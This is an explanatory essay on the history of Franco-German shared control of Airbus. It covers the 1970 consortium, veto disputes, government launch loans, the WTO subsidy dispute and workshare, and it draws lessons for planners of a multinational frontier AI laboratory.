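# How France and Germany Shared Control of Airbus, and What It Shows for a Joint AI Laboratory

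## What Airbus is and why it is compared to a joint AI laboratory

Airbus is a European aerospace company and the world's largest maker of airliners. It also builds helicopters, satellites and military transport aircraft, and it owns large shares in joint ventures that make fighters and missiles. In 2025 it delivered 793 airliners and 392 helicopters, took in €73.4 billion in revenue and ended the year with 165,294 employees, according to its annual results (Airbus, 2026). Airliners brought in €52.6 billion, defence and space €13.4 billion and helicopters €9.0 billion, which add up to slightly more than the total because the divisions sell to one another. About three-quarters of the airliners delivered were from the narrow-body A320 family. In the first nine months of 2026 Airbus delivered another 547 airliners, and at the end of September it had orders for 9,310 more (ATC News, *Airbus reports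 Nine-Month 2026 results*, 2026), which would take nearly twelve years to deliver at the 2025 rate.

The French government owns 10.9 percent of Airbus, the German government 10.8 percent and the Spanish government 4.1 percent. Other investors hold the rest. Government control used to be much closer. For its first thirty years, Airbus was a partnership of national aircraft makers that depended on their governments for money. Each government wanted the aircraft to sell, but it also wanted its own country's factories and engineers to benefit, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Airbus is therefore a long test of how governments that are both partners and industrial rivals can control one strategic enterprise.

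France and Germany, the leading partners throughout, are allies in NATO and fellow members of the European Union. They competed for jobs, technology, factory sites and senior posts, but neither had to fear that the other would use Airbus against it in a war. The case is therefore evidence about industrial rivalry between friendly states, and it offers little guidance on whether military adversaries could share a technology.

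### Why European governments joined forces

In 1970 Boeing delivered 60 percent of the world's large airliners, Douglas, another American firm, delivered 26 percent, and all the European makers together delivered 13 percent. These figures come from *Airbus's Industrial Flight Plan* (Rodriguez 2023), a case study for American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy. Airbus's own published history similarly puts the American share at "more than 80 per cent" when the project was launched. Some years later Bernard Lathière, then head of Airbus, complained in Time's *Flying High with Airbus* that Europe bought a quarter of the world's planes but got only 2 percent of the business as a manufacturer. The 1970 count is the safer guide, because Lathière was arguing for his company.

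American manufacturers led partly because their home market was so large. In 1971 the United States accounted for 57.5 percent of the passenger-miles flown outside China and the Soviet bloc, according to the National Academies, and between 1950 and 1970 American airlines bought two thirds of what American manufacturers produced. With so many customers at home, a manufacturer could spread the cost of a design over a long production run. Military orders also helped. *L'Europe, s'envolera-t-elle?*, Burigana's history of the launch of Airbus based on government archives, traces Boeing's leadership to the 707, its first jet airliner, which Boeing could afford to build because the US Air Force was ordering a tanker version.

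Meanwhile, European governments had each paid for aircraft built by their own national firms, a practice known as the national champion policy. The policy was failing, and British and French manufacturers' deliveries fell by half between 1960 and 1967, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025). Yet these manufacturers kept planning aircraft for the same customers. Sud Aviation in France had a 200-seat design called the Galion, and the British Aircraft Corporation had one of similar capacity. Hawker Siddeley, also British, was working on a stretched version of its Trident and, with two French firms, on a wide-body called the HBN 100. If the firms had built them all, none would have sold enough to cover its costs.

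A rough calculation shows why. According to Rodriguez, the governments expected their joint airliner to cost $532 million to develop (about $4.7 billion in 2023 money), and Boeing has historically needed around 400 deliveries to recover the cost of a new type. Spread over 400 aircraft, $532 million adds $1.3 million to the cost of each. If four designs, each as expensive to develop, split those 400 sales evenly, the development cost per aircraft rises to $5.3 million, and airlines can still buy from Boeing instead. Rodriguez adds that no private investor was ready to finance a direct competitor.

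In July 1967 ministers from France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop an "airbus", then a general word for a large short-haul airliner, with the stated aim of "promoting economic and technological progress in Europe". They feared that their firms would become mere subcontractors for American manufacturers and that European airlines would have to buy every new aircraft from the United States. The economist David Mowery later described the change as a regional version of an old policy, in a panel discussion printed in the National Research Council's *Regional Cooperation in Core Technologies* (1997). He argued that the governments had taken the policy of backing single national firms as far as it could go, but were still as committed as before to an industry that paid high wages, served both civil and military customers and kept them from depending on foreign suppliers.

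The partners had a common reason to cooperate, but they also had reasons to distrust one another, and these surfaced within weeks. In August 1967 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, concluded at a meeting on technology that Britain should "avoid having French leadership on the airframe side of the project", in the words of a record Burigana found in the British archives. If Britain could not lead, Wilson wanted a joint company. German officials were also preparing for hard bargaining, and saw a small jet that German and Dutch firms were building together as a way to strengthen their position in negotiations with the French and the British.

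Britain withdrew in April 1969, officially because Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, had to concentrate on an engine for an American airliner. An internal British paper that Burigana quotes gave more reasons. Airlines had shown too little interest, and the governments would probably lose most of their money. France would not promise to use only Rolls-Royce engines, and neither France nor Germany would consider a rival British design as an alternative joint project. The paper also cited doubts about the experience of the French and German firms and about French industrial leadership. Some of these are ordinary commercial objections, which may well have been enough to make Britain withdraw, but the others concern which country's industry would gain most.

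West Germany had originally agreed to cover 25 percent of the cost, and France and Britain 37.5 percent each. After the British government left, West Germany offered to pay half if France would do the same, and France agreed. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor to design and build the wings. It put £35 million of its own money into machine tools and borrowed another £35 million from the West German government.

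### The partners and how they shared the enterprise

In December 1970 the French and German firms founded Airbus Industrie, a *consortium* in the French legal form of an "economic interest grouping" (GIE). The member firms, each backed by a state, designed and sold aircraft together through the consortium but kept their own factories and accounts.

| Country | Member firm | Joined | Share from 1979 |
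|---|---|---|---|
| France | Aérospatiale, owned by the state | 1970 | 37.9% |
| West Germany | Deutsche Airbus, a joint venture of aircraft makers | 1970 | 37.9% |
| Spain | CASA, largely owned by the state | 1971 | 4.2% |
| Britain | British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley | 1979 | 20% |

The French and German shares are equal, as they had been at every earlier stage. Each side held 50 percent at the foundation and 47.9 percent after Spain joined. This is *parity*, equal weight for the French and German sides in ownership and, in later years, in board seats and senior posts. The present state holdings of 10.9 and 10.8 percent are still close to parity.

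Governments funded the development of new aircraft mainly through *launch loans*, which the manufacturer repays out of sales, usually as a sum on each aircraft delivered. The government recovers the whole loan only if enough aircraft sell, so it carries much of the risk that a bank would refuse.

*Workshare* is the part of design and production that falls to each country. On the first Airbus, the A300, French firms made the cockpit and control systems, German firms made sections of the fuselage, Hawker Siddeley made the wings, and CASA made the horizontal tailplane. *Fair return* is the rule or expectation that a country gets work or other benefits in proportion to what it pays. A government that finances a third of a programme will expect about a third of the contracts, even if other suppliers are better or cheaper.

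Under these arrangements, each member firm gained as an owner when Airbus bought parts cheaply, but gained as a supplier when Airbus paid it more for them. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) told the Senate in 1993 that this dual role contained "an inherent tension" that could make it hard for a partner to identify even its own best interest, let alone that of Airbus as a whole. The commission was assessing a competitor of American industry, but the problem was real, since members did not even have to tell one another what their parts cost to make.

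There was also no higher authority to settle such conflicts. Burigana insists that Airbus was "European" but not a project of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. National governments made the agreements and supplied the money. Mowery doubted that the European Commission could have launched a similar project, because governments fought much harder over how to divide the benefits of programmes that the Union sponsored.

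The main stages of this shared control run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | France, West Germany and Britain agree to develop a joint airliner |
| 1970 | French and German firms found the consortium, Airbus Industrie |
| 2000 | The French, German and Spanish members merge into EADS, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company, which owns 80 percent of Airbus; the British partner keeps 20 percent |
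| 2006–2007 | Faulty wiring delays the giant A380 airliner; EADS buys out the British partner and gives up its system of paired French and German chairmen and chief executives |
| 2012–2013 | A settlement ends the pact by which the main shareholders voted together; governments keep minority stakes and contractual rights over sensitive defence assets |
| Today | The former EADS, now called Airbus, is a listed company with France, Germany and Spain among its shareholders |

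Airbus was slow to succeed commercially. Rodriguez dates its first operating profit to 1990, twenty years after it was founded, while Works in Progress dates profitability to the mid-1990s. In 2003, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, 305 to 281.

### Why planners of AI laboratories ask about Airbus

People who plan jointly run AI laboratories see their countries in the position Europe's aircraft makers were in in 1967. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a few American and Chinese firms dominate the development of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Paris Peace Forum, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It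 proposes that middle-sized powers pool their resources, and it names Airbus as a precedent alongside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Most countries could not afford such a project alone. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who favours one, said in an interview presented by Tom Reed that it would cost a group of allied democracies around $500 billion over four years. Partners would also have to agree on who keeps the *model weights*, because anyone who copies them has the model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model and, as Chatham House explains, determine its behaviour.

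The question became practical on 2 December 2026, when the French presidency announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory that seven countries are setting up with private partners. It is to start work in the second quarter of 2027 with initial funding of over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is a small fraction of Leicht's estimate and, after adjusting for inflation, well below what the governments expected in 1967 to spend on the A300.

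Airbus attracts these planners partly because so few comparable ventures lasted. Unidata, a consortium of French, Dutch and German firms, set out in 1973 to compete with IBM in mainframe computers. It had no clear leadership, each member pushed its own hardware, and the project collapsed within two years. Works in Progress, which tells that story, says Airbus had strong central management from the beginning and focused unusually closely on what airlines wanted. But the essay is sceptical about copying Airbus, arguing that governments are better at supporting firms in established markets where innovation is slow and incremental, and that aircraft product cycles last decades. Developers of frontier AI replace their leading models within months, so a joint laboratory could not count on having the twenty years or more that Airbus took to become profitable.

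## The consortium of 1970 to 2000 and its partners' vetoes

The firms that founded Airbus Industrie wanted to sell aircraft jointly without merging. The GIE, a legal form that French law had offered only since September 1967, suited them. *Article L251-1 of the French Commercial code*, in French Business Law's translation, defines a GIE's purpose as developing its members' businesses, not making profits for itself, and allows it only activities that are auxiliary to theirs. A GIE can own property, sign contracts and go to court. It needs no capital, and its members pay the tax on its profits.

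In exchange, the members give up limited liability and are liable for the grouping's debts with their own assets, according to a guide by the Conseil d'État (2026), France's highest administrative court. At Airbus the liability was joint and several, so a creditor could pursue any one member for a whole debt. Customers came to value this and refused to move their contracts to any legal form that offered a weaker guarantee, according to IRSEM's *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history by Georges Ville. Ville helped negotiate the founding agreement of 1969 for the French state and was finance director of Airbus Industrie from 1974 to 1986. He designed much of the system he defends and blames the German side for many of its troubles, but he also describes its failures in unusual detail.

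Unlimited liability nearly prevented the firms from founding the consortium. Aérospatiale was pledging everything it owned, with the French state behind it, while Deutsche Airbus was a limited company with capital of 50 million marks. The German government had to guarantee 1.5 billion marks of bank finance before the two pledges looked comparable. Some Aérospatiale managers then stalled, because an earlier agreement had made their firm the lead contractor. In November 1970 a committee of the two governments decided that, from January, they would withhold all public money until the consortium existed. The firms founded it in December.

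### What the central office did and what the firms kept

Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft, trained crews, supported airlines after delivery, ran the flight tests and coordinated design and production. It could run sales as it chose within agreed targets. In engineering it depended on its members, and it delegated much of the technical leadership back to Aérospatiale. The members kept their factories, their design offices and most of the purchasing, while Airbus Industrie bought a few expensive items such as engines. Airbus Industrie had about 200 staff in 1974 and 600 at the end of 1977. FlightGlobal reported in 1997 that it had around 2,200, while the members' Airbus businesses employed close to 30,000.

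Airlines paid Airbus Industrie in dollars, and Airbus Industrie paid its suppliers, including its own members, at fixed dollar prices. The members split the remaining profit or loss in proportion to their shares. Each member therefore earned or lost money both on the parts it made and on its share of the consortium's result. Each also carried its own currency risk, since it paid its workers in francs, marks, pounds or pesetas.

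From 1979 until the consortium ended, Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus each held 37.9 percent, British Aerospace 20 percent and Spain's CASA 4.2 percent. The partners based the Spanish stake on Spain's promise that its airline, Iberia, would buy 30 of the 360 aircraft then planned. They offered half that fraction, or 4.17 percent. Iberia signed for four aircraft with options on eight more, then cancelled two years later when Boeing made it a rival offer, but CASA kept its share.

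### How a decision passed from firms to governments

Three bodies governed the consortium. The assembly of members, with one representative per firm, appointed the managing director and approved the accounts. The supervisory board controlled management on the firms' behalf. At first it had five French and five German representatives, joined later by one from CASA. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss chaired it until his death in 1988. The managing director ran daily business within limits the board set. By 1997 the board had shrunk to seven people: a chairman, the presidents of the four member firms, the managing director and the financial controller. They decided on new aircraft, the division of work and any change to the consortium.

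The governments oversaw the firms under an agreement of May 1969. French and German negotiators had written it in about three weeks, hurrying to sign before the French presidential election that followed Charles de Gaulle's resignation. Ville thinks the haste was fortunate, because officials had no time to rewrite the text. He says German auditors would never have accepted some of its clauses. The agreement left the design, the choice of suppliers, the division of work and financial management to the firms. The governments kept control of the choice of engine and the contracts for series production.

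A large decision therefore went from the managing director to the supervisory board and then, if it needed public money, to an intergovernmental committee. When the firms wanted to build another batch of aircraft, for instance, the committee had to approve it, and each government then guaranteed its own firm's borrowing. A smaller executive committee prepared the intergovernmental committee's work, and a French government agency dealt with Airbus Industrie on behalf of all the states.

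The governments had reserved two decisions for themselves, the choice of engine and the approval of production contracts, and they handled both badly. In October 1969 Airbus proposed an American engine from General Electric. French technical officials preferred another American maker, Pratt & Whitney, and the German government wanted to keep Rolls-Royce in the running. After long talks the governments accepted General Electric as the standard engine and Rolls-Royce as an alternative, but no A300 ever used a Rolls-Royce engine. The governments received the production contracts for approval in March 1978 and never replied. Ville suspects they feared that a formal yes would commit them to more spending. The consortium worked under the unsigned contracts. It also kept its books in dollars after French law had begun to require francs, and the authorities tacitly allowed it. Governments interfered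 little in Airbus partly because the agreements were well drafted and partly because the governments avoided making decisions.

Committees were too slow for sales negotiations, so in 1976 the members accepted a simpler procedure. They approved target prices each year, and the sales staff could then negotiate freely. The staff had to return to the members only when an offer fell below an agreed minimum.

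### Britain leaves and returns

The partnership survived the loss of a founding state when the British government withdrew in 1969, but only because a British firm stayed to build the wings. The remaining partners looked for another wing builder in France, Germany and the Netherlands and found none that suited. Dassault, the French maker of fighters and business jets, had the skill, but its designers were busy with their own airliner and would have delayed the A300 by more than a year.

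The wings stayed with Hawker Siddeley. The company paid for 7.4 percent of the aircraft's development, and the West German government financed a further 10 percent that the British firm carried out. In Ville's reading, Bonn did this because German officials hoped Britain would come back, as they expected a partnership of three to be easier than facing the more experienced French alone.

By leaving, Britain gave up its place on the intergovernmental committee. Its firm had no vote in the consortium and no share of the profits, but it kept its work, about a fifth of A300 production. In the Netherlands, the government joined with a 6.6 percent share of the programme, but the manufacturer, Fokker, refused to become a member because it wanted to stay independent. Both countries therefore took part without their government and industry joining together.

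Burigana found in the archives that in 1973 Britain's defence ministry, supported by the Foreign Office, leaned towards rejoining Airbus, while the Department of Trade and Industry was opposed. At the same time, defence and trade officials were considering the GIE as a possible form for the whole European aerospace industry. Britain agreed to rejoin in October 1978, and British Aerospace became a full member on 1 January 1979.

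Britain's stake matched the work it was already doing, but was little more than half of what it had held before 1969. Ian Massey, Airbus's financial controller, said in Kingsley-Jones's *After 30 years, Airbus is ready for its new life* (2000) that Britain might have owned more of the company had it been more visionary. Even with Britain a member, its national airline, British Airways, did not order from Airbus until the late 1990s.

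So Britain lost influence and profit by leaving, but kept most of its work. This was in large part because Hawker Siddeley made a part that the others could not easily get elsewhere, and a foreign government was willing to pay for it. A state whose industry was easier to replace would probably have lost the work as well.

### The power to block

French law lets the members of a GIE choose their own voting rules, including majority voting and giving some members more votes than others. If their contract doesn't set these rules, every decision must be unanimous and each member has one vote, under French Business Law's *Article L251-10*. The Airbus board made decisions by unanimous vote.

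If the members had voted by majority according to their shares, any two of the three large firms could have overruled the third. France and Germany together held 75.8 percent, and Britain with either of them held 57.9 percent. The unanimity rule prevented this, and on paper it gave CASA, with 4.2 percent, the same veto as a partner with nine times its share.

The same rule made Airbus hard to stop once it had started. An official quoted in the company history *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* said that nothing could happen on Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, unless all the partners agreed, but "with the Airbus, they all had to be unanimous to stop us." The 1969 agreement contained no procedure for withdrawal, and the law and finances of winding up a GIE were so obscure that no partner wanted to be the first to try. Ville believes this kept Airbus going through the mid-1970s, when it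 was selling very few aircraft and many people wanted to close it.

Partners could still do a great deal of damage without shutting the consortium down. In May 1974 Air France paid 62 million francs for its first A300, and the consortium had no agreed rule for dividing the money. Ville, three weeks into his job as finance director, sent all of it to Aérospatiale, which had spent far more by then, because he believed both firms had tacitly agreed to this. Deutsche Airbus protested and stopped funding the consortium, Aérospatiale responded by doing the same, and Ville then refused to pass on any receipts. No money moved between the consortium and its members for more than two years, until the board approved a set of principles in September 1976. Ville maintains that the freeze was useful because nothing milder would have kept senior people negotiating.

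Appointments could stall in the same way. Airbus needed a technical director from July 1974, but the general manager, Roger Béteille, supported one candidate, Deutsche Airbus proposed another, and the partners could not agree. Béteille did the job himself until February 1976, when illness forced his candidate to withdraw.

Early in 1977 the German partner decided to cut production from two aircraft a month to one, just as the market was beginning to recover. According to Ville, this broke the consortium's own statutes. But no aircraft could leave the factory without its German fuselage sections, so the supervisory board ratified the cut in February. Any member that controlled an essential part had this kind of veto, whatever the voting rules were. The firms needed two years to return to the old rate, and the lost output came to twelve aircraft.

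The French were no more loyal. Between 1975 and 1977 the French government pursued a 150-seat airliner with the American firm McDonnell Douglas, and a junior minister advised the head of Airbus not to tell the Germans. The talks failed because McDonnell Douglas wanted to keep all the advanced work and the sales. One of the minister's advisers later admitted to Ville that Paris had been ready to break up Airbus for the deal.

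### Owners who were also suppliers

Because the members both owned the consortium and supplied it, they could profit by overcharging it. Suppose Aérospatiale charged 100 million more than its parts were worth. The consortium's profit would fall by 100 million, but Aérospatiale, with a 37.9 percent share, would bear only 37.9 million of that loss. It would gain 62.1 million overall, at its partners' expense.

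| Member | Gain as supplier (millions) | Loss as owner (millions) | Net result (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aérospatiale | +100 | −37.9 | +62.1 |
| Deutsche Airbus | 0 | −37.9 | −37.9 |
| British Aerospace | 0 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| CASA | 0 | −4.2 | −4.2 |

A member with a share *s* keeps 1 − *s* of any overcharge, so the smallest owner has the strongest incentive to overcharge. CASA, with 4.2%, would have kept 95.8 million of a 100 million overcharge. If all four firms overcharged in proportion to their shares, their gains and losses would cancel out. Even then, the managers in Toulouse would be relying on inflated costs and might turn down a sale that would have made money for the group.

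The arithmetic also discouraged firms from passing on savings. If Aérospatiale learned to make its parts for 100 million less and passed all of it on, only 37.9 million would come back to it. The fixed prices were meant to fix this by letting a firm keep everything it saved after agreeing a price. Ville calls them the main source of productivity gains in the system. The weak point was setting the prices. Experts from all the partners negotiated them together, so each firm could challenge the others, but they often finished only after production had begun, and the consortium used provisional figures until the talks ended.

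Ville saw a small, clear example of the conflict in insurance. The partners' own departments arranged cover for Airbus Industrie, and they put protecting their own firms' policies first. When Ville took over the negotiations and made insurers compete, the premiums fell by two thirds, which annoyed the partners' specialists.

The central office could not see what the firms' parts cost to make, and judged each sale by its price instead of its profit. FlightGlobal found in 1997 that even the partners thought it almost impossible to calculate Airbus's exact profit, because of the four currencies, the different accounting standards and the prices they charged one another. When Massey wanted savings in the mid-1990s, all he could tell the shareholders was "I don't care what your costs are, but cut them by 25%."

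### The case for the consortium and its "genetic limits"

The GIE nevertheless had advantages at the start. It was cheap to set up because it needed no capital, and no country had to surrender its national manufacturer. Massey doubted that Airbus would have happened without it, and listed joint liability, simple taxation, flexibility and the absence of a dominant partner among its merits. In principle, the assembly could also dissolve it and every firm would still have its factories. That probably made joining easier, although leaving proved difficult in practice.

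The consortium form does not appear to have crippled Airbus commercially. Its share of the world market rose from 17 to 40 percent while Jean Pierson was managing director, from 1985 to 1998, according to Airbus' *Jean Pierson*. FlightGlobal judged in 1997 that Airbus had mostly kept pace with Boeing in prices and production times.

Yet Pierson said publicly in the mid-1990s that the GIE had reached its "genetic limits", which upset several of his shareholders. A weak dollar and the prospect of a price war with Boeing had made cutting costs urgent, but the central office had little authority over costs. Ville compared the office to a child trying to give orders to its parents. Massey complained that unanimity "hampers reactivity and soundness of major business decisions".

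Airbus also had difficulty raising money. Each firm financed its own part of a new aircraft, so Airbus could develop aircraft only as fast as its members' finances and priorities allowed. The planned A3XX, which became the A380, would cost about $11 billion, and Massey said that Airbus could not undertake it under the old structure. An ordinary company with published accounts could borrow or sell shares itself.

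### From consortium to company

Around 1991, a report to the four governments suggested converting Airbus into a company, The Independent recalled in 1999, but the partners repeatedly postponed the decision. Early in 1997 they agreed to convert it. The French government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the partners had given themselves until the end of that year to agree on the value of each firm's assets and until 31 December 1999 to combine them.

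If Airbus became a company, each firm would hand over its factories in return for shares, so a higher valuation would give it more votes and more profit. The factories were hard to value because their earnings depended on what the consortium paid for their parts, and the firms had kept their costs secret for decades. The talks bogged down in squabbles over these valuations, according to Aviation Strategy's *What does EADS mean for Airbus and the A3XX*, and by 1998 the plan had collapsed.

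Insiders gave Kingsley-Jones another explanation. British Aerospace and the German partner, by then part of DaimlerChrysler, were discussing a merger, and Aérospatiale feared that the two would push it aside. If the old proportions had carried over into an ordinary company, a merged British and German owner would have held 57.9 percent, enough to control it. As long as Airbus remained a GIE, Aérospatiale could still veto decisions. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the valuations would determine how much control each owner had.

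The journalist Julian Moxon reported that in November 1998 Pierson's successor, Noël Forgeard, insisted that the conversion was too urgent to wait for a wider merger of European aerospace firms. Moxon also reported that the president of Aérospatiale, Yves Michot, was still linking the conversion to the merger the following June. The deadlock ended when the French, German and Spanish members agreed to merge into EADS. Airbus then had two owners instead of four, and in June 2000 they signed the deal to convert it.

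The new company, Airbus SAS, replaced the consortium in 2001. EADS, which owned 80 percent of it, and BAE Systems, the successor of British Aerospace, transferred their Airbus factories to the company. The profits on a fuselage section and on the finished aircraft now belonged to the same company, so a national firm could no longer profit by overcharging the others. Some 41,000 people worked in four national subsidiaries, and the Airbus executives in Toulouse gained authority over operations that had belonged to the member firms.

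Changing the owners' incentives was not enough to make the four subsidiaries work as one. FlightGlobal wrote in 2010 that Airbus had become a single company in 2001 "on paper at least", and that in 2007 its managers were still trying to get rid of trading arrangements left over from the GIE.

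## Government loans and the division of work between countries

Each Airbus partner had to pay for its own part of a new aircraft, and few could have done so without their governments, which lent them part of the money. American Compass (2023) puts the total of this launch aid at more than $22 billion by 2018.

*Die Europäisierung des EADS-Konzerns* (Behrens and Clouet, 2009) describes the loans as one side of an exchange in which each country put state finance into the joint enterprise and received a suitable share of the jobs and plants.

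### How a launch loan works

A national firm applied to its own government for a loan, with a plan for its part of the aircraft and a sales forecast. Aérospatiale went to Paris, Deutsche Airbus to Bonn and British Aerospace to London. If the government agreed, it signed a contract with the firm that set the amount, the interest and a repayment schedule based on the number of aircraft delivered. The government paid out the money during development, when the firm was spending heavily and did not yet have the aircraft to sell.

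Once airlines began to receive the aircraft, the government collected a levy on each one, which European Sources Online's *Time for Europe to scrap launch aid?* (2005) calls a royalty on sales. If Airbus sold fewer aircraft than the schedule required, the levies ended with the last delivery, and the state lost the rest of the loan and could not seize any assets to recover it. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in a passage reproduced by Leeham News (2010), called the contracts "unsecured loans granted to Airbus on back-loaded and success-dependent repayment terms". Back-loaded means the largest payments came late.

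The A380, a double-deck airliner launched in 2000, shows what happens when sales fall short. Airbus delivered only 251 before it stopped production in 2021. The governments have kept the loan terms secret, so the example below uses assumed terms. A government borrows €1 billion at 5 percent a year and lends it to Airbus at the end of 2003. It expects Airbus to deliver 500 aircraft at a steady rate from 2007 to 2021.

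A levy of €2 million per aircraft would repay the €1 billion after 500 deliveries, but without interest. The levy would have to be about €3.35 million to cover the government's borrowing costs as well, because the money comes back between four and eighteen years after the government lent it.

| Assumed loan of €1,000 million | 500 delivered | 251 delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Total levies at €2 million each | €1,000 million | €502 million |
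| Total levies at €3.35 million each | €1,675 million | €841 million |
| What the €3.35 million levies are worth at the end of 2003, at 5 percent a year | about €1,000 million | about €502 million |

With the higher levy and 251 deliveries, the state gets back €841 million, 16 percent less than it lent. Including its own interest costs, it loses half of what it lent. Back-loaded levies would make the loss larger, because Airbus never built the aircraft on which the highest levies would have been due.

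The German government did worse than this example. It had lent €942 million for the A380 and had recovered only a third by March 2019, a month after Airbus announced the end of production, according to Bloomberg's *European taxpayers face hard landing from Airbus A380's demise*. The economy ministry confirmed to Rinke, Hummel and Shalal (2019) that €600 million was outstanding. Other governments may have recovered a different share, because Bloomberg's source said some had accepted low interest in exchange for fast repayment, while others had negotiated higher rates over a longer period.

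The terms could also change after signature. In 2018 Airbus persuaded the governments to cut its future repayments, mainly on the A380, by €1.2 billion. The cut applied only to interest. Airbus had also wanted to replace the levies with a single fee, according to AJOT's *Airbus super jumbo sheds financial weight in new state aid deal*. In the same month Tom Enders, then chief executive, wrote to the British government committing Airbus to stay in the United Kingdom. The timing doesn't prove a bargain, but a government that also wants Airbus factories is in a weak position to insist on the original loan terms.

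DW's *Airbus scraps production of A380 superjumbo* reported that Airbus expected governments to forgive about €1 billion of loans when it ended the A380. The company announced a net profit of €3.1 billion the same week. Kevin Farnsworth, an academic who monitors British aid to companies, told Bloomberg that this was unusual because states normally rescue firms that are close to bankruptcy. Enders replied to such criticism that the governments had knowingly entered a "risk partnership". He was right that the contracts were meant to move risk to the governments, but the trade dispute with the United States centred on whether they had charged enough for taking it.

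### Did the public money pay off?

The loans may have been a good investment overall even though one aircraft failed. In 1995 the economists Damien Neven and Paul Seabright tried to assess the investment in Airbus as a whole. They had no reliable accounts, so they estimated Airbus's effects by simulating the airliner market. They concluded that Europe would probably earn a comfortable return on the public money it had invested.

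Most of that return came out of Boeing's profits, and airlines and passengers gained only a little. A new competitor normally lowers prices, but in this industry it also raises costs. Aircraft become cheaper to build as a manufacturer's production grows, so when three manufacturers share a market that two had served, each builds fewer aircraft and spends more on each one. Airbus also weakened McDonnell Douglas, the smaller American manufacturer, whose later merger with Boeing removed some of the competition that Airbus had added.

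Seabright's *National and European Champions* returned to the study ten years later. Nobody had contested the study at the time, and Seabright thought later events had confirmed it. But he warned that subsidies of this kind defeat their purpose if both sides use them, because each side mostly takes profits from the other. He also doubted that governments could repeat the success in many other industries. An airliner maker needs a great deal of money and the patience to stay with one design, and its customers have a need that is fairly simple to state, which is to carry a certain number of passengers a certain distance on as little fuel as possible. Seabright listed most kinds of software among the industries that work differently.

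Seabright found no good evidence that politicians choose projects less well than private investors do. He argued that their weakness is that they cannot bring themselves to close failed projects. This arguably helped Airbus, since a private lender might well have given up during the company's first twenty years. But he was writing in 2005, two years before Airbus delivered the first A380, so neither he nor the original study counted the losses on that aircraft.

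### The 1992 agreement and the WTO dispute

American manufacturers had complained about the loans for years, and in 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit support on both sides. A government could lend a manufacturer at most 33 percent of the cost of developing a new large airliner, and the manufacturer had to repay the loan within 17 years. The agreement also limited indirect support, such as military research that helped a company build airliners, to 3 percent of the yearly turnover of each side's airliner industry and 4 percent of any one company's.

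The A380 loans came to about €3.3 billion, or $3.7 billion at the 2019 exchange rate. That is roughly a third of the $11 billion Airbus first expected to spend on the aircraft, and a fifth of the approximately $18 billion it finally cost. The agreement lasted twelve years. Airbus' *WTO EU/US Trade Dispute Concerning Alleged Subsidies* (2019) accuses the United States of repeatedly breaking it, most blatantly through the aid Washington State gave Boeing for its 787. The American government took the opposite view, and in 2004 it withdrew from the agreement and filed a complaint with the WTO. The European Union filed its own complaint about Boeing.

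In its WTO case, the United States listed more than 300 subsidies to Airbus spanning almost forty years (Lester 2011, *The WTO EC*). In 2010 the panel found that governments had lent Airbus about $15 billion at below-market interest rates and that every Airbus model had benefited. The WTO's Appellate Body confirmed the main findings in 2011, according to *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies*, by the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which brought the case.

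The ruling did not outlaw all launch loans. WTO rules ban subsidies that depend on exports, but most other subsidies break the rules only if they harm another member's industry. The panel had found that the German, Spanish and British loans for the A380 were banned subsidies, as USTR's *Fighting Unfair Trade Practices, Winning at the WTO* reports, but the Appellate Body overturned this. A government could therefore still lend money for a new aircraft and be repaid from sales, provided it charged what a private investor would have charged for the same risk.

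In 2018, the Appellate Body ruled on whether Europe had complied. It held that Europe had no duty to withdraw subsidies that had expired before December 2011, or to remove any harm they were still causing. That left the loans for the A380 and for the A350, a newer long-distance airliner. The Appellate Body found that without these loans Airbus could not have launched the A350 when and as it did, or kept the A380 on the market, and that Boeing had lost significant sales as a result. It rejected the panel's finding on narrow-body aircraft because the analysis was insufficient. The strongest evidence that the loans still mattered therefore concerns the large aircraft, but most of the airliners Airbus now delivers are from the narrow-body A320 family.

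In October 2019 the WTO authorised American tariffs on about $7.5 billion of European goods, and it later authorised European tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods because of subsidies to Boeing. Winemakers and farmers bore some of the cost of these tariffs, although the dispute was about aircraft. USTR (2021) announced in June 2021 that the two sides had suspended the tariffs for five years and that both intended to finance airliners on market terms. DW noted at the time that both also had a reason to end the dispute because China's state-owned manufacturer Comac was trying to enter the market.

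The truce was due to expire in July 2026. The European Union decided on 25 June to extend it. The United States had not officially done the same by late July, but both sides had in practice dropped the case, according to Hepher and Shepardson's *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. A new loan has reopened the argument. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending arm, announced a €3 billion loan to Airbus, its largest ever to a company. Boeing asked the US government to obtain the terms. On 26 October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office had received "no details about this loan", and the European Union answered that it remained committed to the 2021 deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026).

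The bank calls the loan a normal one that carries interest, and Airbus's finance director says the terms match the market. Outsiders can't check these claims without seeing the contract. New tariffs still look unlikely. The economist Zhao Yongsheng put the chance at almost nil in an interview with Gao (2026), *空客获30亿欧元贷款惹怒美方，美欧航空补贴休战再起波澜？*, and expected Washington to use the complaint as leverage in wider trade talks.

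### Which country makes what

The loans and the division of work reinforced each other. A government lent its national firm money for a particular part of the aircraft, and the firm bought tools and trained people to make that part. When Airbus planned its next model, the same firm was usually the cheapest and least risky choice, and its government was ready to lend again. As a result, the work on every later airliner was divided in roughly the same way as the work on the A300.

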